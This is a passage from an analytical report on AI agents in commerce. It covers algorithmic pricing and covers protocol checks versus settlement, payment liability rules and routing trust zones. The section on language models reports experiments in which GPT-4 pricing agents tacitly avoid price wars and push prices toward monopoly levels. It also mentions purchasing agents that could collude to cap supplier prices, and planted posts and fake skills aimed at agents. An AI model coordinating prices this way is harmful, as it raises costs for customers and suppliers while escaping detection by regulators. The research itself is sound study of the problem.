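Software that constantly monitors rivals' prices can therefore remove a station's reason to cut its own. The stations don't need a secret agreement, and every price they display is genuine.

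Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this effect in Germany, where such software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stations there must report their prices to a public database, but nobody publishes which stations use the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, explain in an article of the same title how the team inferred it. They looked for sudden changes in four habits:

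- how often a station changed its price in a day
- how fast it responded to rivals
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

A station counted as a user if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly around the summer of 2017.

Simply comparing stations that use the software with those that don't could mislead, because a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would. A brand's head office may subsidise the software, but conditions at one station are unlikely to affect that decision.

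On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase, which suggests that the software did more than improve demand forecasts, since better forecasts should have helped them too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none did. Stations in those areas also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. An earlier draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), reports that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in an area adopted. This fits the idea that the programs gradually learned to avoid undercutting each other.

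The German study has no direct evidence that any company intended this, and it relies on inference to identify who used the software. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg 2025) uses detailed records of which Swedish stations used which software. Only a handful used AI, and their average margins were somewhat lower, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon rush. This may not contradict the German result, because margins in Germany rose only where all the local stations used AI, and with so few users in Sweden, most probably had no rival that also used it.

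### Language models that avoid price wars

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether general-purpose models would behave similarly. Two agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. Each round, an agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Both agents were told to maximise long-run profit. Neither was told to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages.

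A formula determined how much each firm sold. In its basic version, firm 1's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ were

sales₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. Each unit cost $1 to supply. Under this formula, if each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's current price, both charge about $1.47 and earn $22 a round. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92 and earn $34 a round from each.

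Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, using GPT-4. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. Instructions that stressed long-run profit brought the firms close to a monopolist's profits, while instructions that mentioned selling more by undercutting the competitor led to lower prices. The researchers also restarted some runs from an earlier point, after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so the aim of avoiding one was at least part of the cause of the high prices. They report that the main result also holds with the newer GPT-5.2.

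Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the circumstances. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that matching agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one agent valued future profits less than the other, and to 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding competitors also broke up the collusion, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not.

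Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, show that the software around the model also affects prices. Agents that set one price each round after seeing the full history of rivals' prices could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and periodically updated a range of possible prices, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An inspector who read only the instructions and tested only the model could miss this difference.

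None of the safeguards from routing would detect the problem, because the sellers make no false claims and stay within their mandates. Competition law may not help much either. Clark and Ershov write that in most jurisdictions a firm can adopt pricing software on its own without breaking competition law, because the legal test is whether rivals communicated. Germany's public database made it possible to measure the rise in margins, but if agents negotiate a separate price with each customer, outsiders may have no data to detect a similar rise.

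### Five predictions

These predictions are inferences from the routing record and the evidence on agents, and no study has tested them.

1. **Most failures that reach many owners at once will start as accidents and spread through a large intermediary.** A marketplace, model company or tool registry connects thousands of owners, and mistakes are usually more common than attacks. In routing, global leaks have outnumbered global hijacks. The evidence on agents is weaker and partly points the other way, since the planted posts on Moltbook and the fake skills on ClawHub were deliberate. The prediction would look wrong if most of the first 20 failures to affect 100 or more owners began as attacks, or spread without a large intermediary.

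2. **Disputes over access will outlast technical incidents.** Almost everyone gains from repairing a fault, but a company may prolong a dispute if it expects better terms. The worst routing faults lasted hours, while Cogent and Hurricane Electric's dispute has lasted more than 15 years. Amazon filed a new complaint against Perplexity over ten months after it first sued. If large companies usually settled such disputes within a month, or if technical faults commonly took longer than that to repair, this prediction would fail.

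3. **Voluntary security measures will spread slowly until large companies make them the default.** As with RPKI, early adopters gain little until others join. Bucknall and colleagues recount that half of the most popular websites still didn't encrypt connections by default in 2017, 17 years after the standard appeared. Free certificates, browser warnings and a US government mandate helped to change that. They also cite a study that found flaws in how 96.6% of the MCP servers it tested registered new client programs. MCP now prefers another method but keeps the old one for compatibility. Against this prediction would be a rapid rise in signed mandates, to a majority of agents' purchases within two years, without any big marketplace, payment company or agent maker requiring them.

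4. **In ordinary purchases, false claims will mostly cost the owner whose agent believed them.** Unlike a network that accepts a false route, an agent usually puts its own owner's money at risk, as in the Salesforce-led study. Records of disputed purchases would count against the prediction if outsiders regularly lost more than the buyers did.

5. **Prices will rise in some markets where two or three sellers all use agents that can see one another's prices, and nobody will report an incident.** Fast responses make undercutting unprofitable, as they appear to have done at German petrol stations. The experiments with language models show that agents can reach the same result without communicating. If margins in such markets stayed level or fell after every seller adopted agents, with costs and demand unchanged, the prediction would be wrong.

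## When do protocol checks work better than settlement between the parties?

A firm whose agents deal with strangers can protect itself through protocol checks and settlement. A protocol check is a test that software runs before it acts on a message, as a router does when it rejects a route that contradicts a Route Origin Authorization (ROA). In a settlement, the owners, or an arbiter they have agreed on, work out afterwards what went wrong and who should pay. Networks use both methods. They use RPKI to check where routes originate, but Cogent and Level 3 had to negotiate an end to their dispute in 2005.

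### How the two remedies compare

A protocol check can stop a payment in a fraction of a second, before it leaves. Settlement takes days at best, and years if the dispute goes to court. But settlement is quicker to set up, because two firms can sign a contract within a week, while RPKI needed more than a decade to cover most routes.

A check can only compare a message with something that somebody recorded in advance. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, describes a booking that would pass such a check. An agent books a connecting flight that meets all the traveller's requirements but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The signatures and the price are fine. A person looking at the ticket would see the problem, and the traveller could reasonably argue that a usable ticket was part of the instruction.

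Checks are usually better at protecting people outside the deal. When a large carrier rejects a false route, all its customers benefit, including those who know nothing about RPKI. A settlement binds only the parties, who may both be happy with an arrangement that harms somebody else. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes how purchasing agents for different buyers could agree to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. The buyers would have no reason to complain, and checks on signatures and mandates wouldn't stop the agreement either, so the suppliers would need help from a competition authority.

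Settlement works for two firms even if nobody else adopts it, whereas a Route Origin Authorization (ROA) has no effect until other networks act on it. Checks on a firm's own agents, such as spending limits, also work as soon as the firm adopts them.

A wrong entry in a record that many firms consult can cut someone off everywhere at once, as the false ROAs did to Orange España, whereas a wrong settlement usually affects one dispute and may be open to appeal. Even a good check also refuses some honest orders. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders a month, 50 of them faulty, and each faulty order costs $60 to sort out. A check that catches 40 of them saves $2,400. If it costs 5 cents per order and wrongly refuses 100 good orders that would each have earned $20, its total cost is $2,500, so the supplier would do slightly better without it. If it wrongly refuses only 20, the total cost falls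 to $900 and the check is clearly worthwhile. Even with 100 wrong refusals, the check is worthwhile if each faulty order means a $600 payment that nobody can recover.

Checks give power to whoever keeps the records or issues the credentials. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), the most valuable position in payments between businesses is shifting towards those who decide what purchasing software may do. Settlement favours the side that can afford a long dispute or insist on its own contract. Goodwin's lawyers note that large merchants can use contracts to pass the risk of disputed purchases to agent companies, but smaller merchants are less likely to have that leverage.

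### Five cases

| Case | What a check can do | What settlement can do | Better suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity: a thief's agent orders parts in a repair shop's name | Stop the order, if the supplier requires a credential that the thief lacks | Divide the loss between the shop and the supplier; recover it only if someone finds the thief | Check |
| Exceeded mandate: an agent spends $16,000 after its owner has cut the limit to $10,000 | Stop the order, if the software consults the current limit | Decide whether the seller could rely on the old limit | Check, with settlement if it fails |
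| False factual claim: a supplier's agent reports a sold-out part as in stock | Catch the claim, if there is a reliable stock record to compare it with | Order a refund when the part doesn't arrive | Usually settlement |
| Ambiguous agreement: "authorised" means "reserve the part" to one side and "ship it" to the other | Require a fixed format, which removes some ambiguities | Decide what each side could reasonably have understood | Settlement |
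| Refusal to deal: Amazon blocks Meta's Muse | Confirm that the visitor is Muse | Agree on terms of access, if both companies want a deal | Settlement |

When an agent exceeds its mandate, a protocol check works well only if whoever runs it has the relevant information. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Mastercard warns that credentials can be valid and still not match what the customer intended.

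A better check might end some refusals to deal. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that in November, JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents from shopping with credit card details its customers had given them. A payment token limited to one purchase might address a bank's concern about shared card details, but it wouldn't resolve Amazon's dispute with Meta over control of the customer.

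### What owners need before they can settle

Owners can settle a dispute cheaply only if they have prepared for it. They need signed records from both sides, agreed meanings for key terms, time to cancel, and a person or body with the power to decide.

If each firm keeps only its own log, either can accuse the other of editing its log. It is better for each agent to sign every message it sends and include a digital fingerprint of the message before it, and for both firms to keep a full copy. If one firm later changes or removes a message, the fingerprints no longer match the other firm's copy. The shared log proves what each agent told the other, but not that it was true.

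*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft wording for key terms. The European Law Institute is developing the model terms with UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law commission, but had not approved the May 2026 draft. The hardest term to define is "unexpected outcome". The draft gives three versions, and the choice between them determines when an owner can disown something its agent did.

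Suppose a contract between a repair shop and a parts supplier allows automated orders up to $10,000. The shop has privately limited its agent to $200, but the agent orders 40 alternators for $5,600.

- If "unexpected" means outside the limits in the contract, the shop has to pay.
- If it means outside the settings that the agent's user chose, the shop can disown the order.
- If it means outside what the parties could reasonably expect, the answer might depend on how many parts the shop usually buys.

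The supplier should insist on the limits in the contract, because it can't see the shop's private settings.

Two versions of the draft's attribution term let an owner disown an unexpected outcome by giving "prompt notice". Under one of them, an owner who gives late notice or none remains bound. But "prompt" is too vague for agents that can order and ship within minutes. A fixed cancellation period would be clearer. The supplier could wait two hours before packing any order above $1,000. This would delay urgent orders, so it makes little sense for a $140 part.

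In another version, the two owners review the action together and decide whether to cancel it. If the supplier refuses to cancel, the shop is no better off. The contract should therefore name someone who can decide, such as a marketplace's complaints team or an arbitrator (a private judge whose decisions the parties agree to accept). Courts in most countries enforce arbitrators' decisions from abroad under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention, so arbitration suits a disputed order of servers between firms in different countries. But an arbitrator's fee would easily exceed the price of one alternator.

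### The law and the card rules in 2026

The law in some places already recognises contracts between machines. Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* reproduces Ohio's rules, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms.

The United Nations has a template for countries that want similar rules. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with a guide by UNCITRAL (2025), has legal force only where a country enacts it. Its main provisions for agents are:

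- **Validity.** A court may not reject a contract solely because no person reviewed or intervened in what the automated system did.
- **Attribution.** An agent's action belongs to whomever the parties' agreed procedure names. If they have no such procedure, it belongs to the person who used the agent for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.
- **Unexpected actions.** In an optional article, one side can't rely on an action that the other side could not reasonably have expected, if it knew or should have known that the other side didn't expect it.

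If a supplier's agent offered a $1,400 engine for $1.40, the optional article would probably let the supplier out of the sale, since the buyer should have recognised the mistake. The article would not help a supplier whose agent had just agreed to a poor price.

UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. Even when an action is attributed to the shop, a country's other laws determine what the shop owes. The Model Law also doesn't cover the owner's dispute with the agent's supplier. Goodwin's lawyers find a similar gap in the United States, where courts would have to decide case by case, based on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist.

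The outcome also depends on how the agent paid. Goodwin's analysis covers the first three of these methods under US law, and FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, from another law firm, covers the fourth:

- **Consumer's bank account.** The law presumes that the customer authorised the transfer if the customer gave the agent access, even if the agent exceeded its instructions.
- **Consumer's credit card.** The payment probably counts as authorised, but the customer can dispute goods that were not accepted or not delivered as agreed. The merchant usually bears the loss.
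- **Business bank transfer.** If the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the customer generally has to bear the loss, even if nobody authorised the payment.
- **Stablecoin through x402.** This protocol lets agents pay with digital currency tied to ordinary money. Payment is immediate, and the customer has no right to reverse it.

Card networks also have rules. In a chargeback, the bank that issued the card reverses a payment and the merchant can contest the reversal. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), by a company that sells chargeback services to merchants, describes Visa's rules of 24 October 2026. The rules make the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. They also require an order confirmation that stays available for at least 120 days. But they contain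 no separate procedure for disputes over agents, so banks must use the ordinary procedures.

Once a dispute goes beyond simple fraud, it is largely unresolved how the merchant, card issuer and agent company should divide the losses, according to *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, an article by the payment processor Worldpay. Visa's consultants write that purchases with no human present need new liability frameworks.

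American Express has announced a more generous scheme for some of its US credit cards, though it had not started when the company described it in *The next generation of commerce*. The company promises to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's mistake. The agent must be registered and must have sent the company an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. Customers must also try to return the goods first. A claim may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" headphones. Settlement under this scheme therefore depends on a protocol check made before the purchase.

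### One disputed alternator

Suppose a repair shop's agent needs an alternator for a 2018 Toyota Camry with a six-cylinder engine. It asks a supplier's agent whether a reconditioned one at $140 will fit, and the supplier's agent replies that it fits every 2018 Camry. The shop's mandate and the signed checkout mention the car but not the engine. The shop's agent pays with the shop's Visa card through a registered agent provider. When the part arrives, it fits only the four-cylinder model.

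1. The shop looks for a failed check and finds none. The signatures are genuine, the price is within the limit, and the part matches the signed checkout.
2. The shop asks for a refund. The supplier points out that the checkout does not mention a six-cylinder engine, so the shop produces the agents' conversation. If the supplier's agent signed its answer, the supplier can't plausibly deny it. If not, the supplier can question the shop's log. AP2's signed documents wouldn't settle this, because they cover the order and the payment but not the conversation before them.
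3. The supplier argues that it never meant its agent to make such a promise. Under the Model Law, the statement would still be the supplier's. The exception for unexpected actions wouldn't help, because nothing about a $140 part suggested to the shop that the answer was a mistake.
4. The supplier still refuses, so the shop asks its bank for a chargeback. It shouldn't claim that the payment was unauthorised, since the agent stayed within its mandate. It should claim that the part was not as described. The supplier can then try to show that the order matched the mandate and the listing.
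5. If the signed answer persuades the bank, the shop gets its $140 back. With only an unsigned log, it could easily lose.

Meanwhile, the driver has spent several days without a car. The driver gets no money from the chargeback and has no contract with the supplier. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner's terms would not change this, because the terms apply only between the parties that sign them.

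The supplier could prevent similar disputes by adding an engine field to its orders and having software compare that field with the parts catalogue. Later customers would then benefit from a check that exists only because the shop complained.

### Groups that bind their members to checks

Network operators have also tried a middle course, in which members of a group commit to certain checks. In 2014 several operators founded MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security). Members promise, among other things, to block illegitimate announcements from their customers and to publish the prefixes they will originate. In *A path forward*, Clark, Testart and colleagues (2024) count 968 member organisations in May 2024, which ran 1.7% of the internet's networks. Many of the largest providers had not joined.

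Most members seem to keep these promises. Clark and colleagues cite an analysis of May 2022 data in which 5% of member providers failed the requirement to register their prefixes and 16% failed the filtering requirement. These rates alone can't show that joining improved anyone's behaviour, because careful operators are more likely to join. But without reliable enforcement, the promises still leave a sizeable gap in compliance. Stricter audits could reduce it, but they would cost money and make membership less attractive.

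MANRS also gives a provider little to sell, because the provider's customers can still receive false routes that entered through a carelessly run network elsewhere. Clark and colleagues, who include researchers at the internet measurement centre CAIDA, propose a "zone of trust" to change this. Members of the zone would all connect to one another, directly or through other members, and check routes at the zone's edge.

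In the earlier example of invented networks, suppose North and South are members and University, a customer of South, wants to steal Bookshop's traffic.

1. Bookshop announces its prefix to North. North confirms that Bookshop may use that network number and that prefix, marks the route VERIFIED and passes it to South.
2. University announces the forged path "University, Bookshop" to South. Members can't confirm a path with more than one network in it, so South accepts the route without a mark. If University had added the mark itself, South would have removed it.
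3. South would normally prefer the route from its paying customer. The zone's rules require it to prefer a VERIFIED route to the same prefix, so it sends the traffic through North.

The forgery fails even though nobody proved it was false. Origin validation alone would have let it through. But the rule compares only routes to the same prefix. To stop University from announcing a smaller block, Bookshop would also need a ROA with a tight maximum length, and South would have to reject invalid routes.

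This design works well with partial adoption. Clark and colleagues found that 581 MANRS members already formed a connected region of 766 networks, about 1% of the internet's total. If those members followed the zone's rules, they would protect the 28,592 networks that buy connections directly from them, more than a third of all active networks. Providers could advertise this protection, which would give them a commercial reason to join. Customers that also have connections outside the zone could still receive false routes through those connections. The estimate also assumes that members do their checks properly, but in 2022 one in six MANRS providers did not do their filtering properly.

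A parts marketplace could apply the same idea to agents, an arrangement Reid and colleagues would call federated governance. It could verify each supplier's identity, require signed stock reports, mark the suppliers that comply and suspend those that cheat. Buyers' agents would prefer marked suppliers. Enforcement might be harder than in routing, though, because outsiders can't see private orders. They would have to trust the marketplace to audit suppliers even though it earns money from their sales.

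### Can a group shut out its rivals?

Whoever can suspend a network for cheating can also exclude a competitor. To join the zone of trust, a network must either be one of the largest carriers or buy a connection from an existing member. A small provider whose own providers stay outside the zone could therefore lose customers to members, even if it filters routes perfectly.

Card networks have similar power over agents. Visa can disqualify an agent provider from its programme, and American Express will cover mistakes only by agents it has registered. Lawyers at FBT Gibbons expect that competition law may eventually have to address the conditions payment companies set for access.

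Suppose the largest agent makers form a group and require new members to pass a $500,000 security audit. The fee is trivial for a company with a billion dollars in annual revenue, but it is a quarter of annual revenue for a start-up that brings in $2 million. The audit might be necessary, or it might mainly protect the group's founding members from competition, and customers would find it hard to tell which.

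This is a serious objection, but without an entry test the group couldn't vouch for its members. It would be better to control how the group uses the test. The founders should have to pass it too, and the group should publish its criteria and give reasons when it rejects someone. Appeals should go to a person who doesn't work for a competitor. Fees could also depend on the applicant's size. These measures would slow the group down, so it might need the power to suspend a dangerous agent immediately and hear the appeal afterwards.

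### Where each remedy depends on the other

Protocol checks are most justified when a loss would be fast and permanent and there is a reliable record to check against. If an agent sends a stablecoin payment to a thief, an arbitrator can order the thief to return it, but someone has to find the thief first. Checking the recipient's identity before paying costs far less. It also protects small firms that can't afford a lawsuit, and it applies equally to false credentials from large and small suppliers.

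The argument for settlement is that it can handle cases nobody foresaw or could write down in advance. The traveller with one hour to change planes and the shop with the wrong alternator both needed someone to consider what a sensible buyer would have meant. Settlement is also the only one of the two remedies that can resolve disagreements about price, because two firms can verify every fact and still want different terms.

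Even a well-designed check needs an appeals process. If a registry revokes the wrong firm's credential, or two companies claim the same one, the software that reads the registry can't resolve the problem. Settlement also needs checks, because whoever decides a dispute has to know which firms took part and whether their records are genuine.

In the Salesforce-led study, the escrow agent denied the buyer a refund in the dispute over the $428 order. A person hearing an appeal with access to both sides' records could have spotted the wrong postcode and returned the money.
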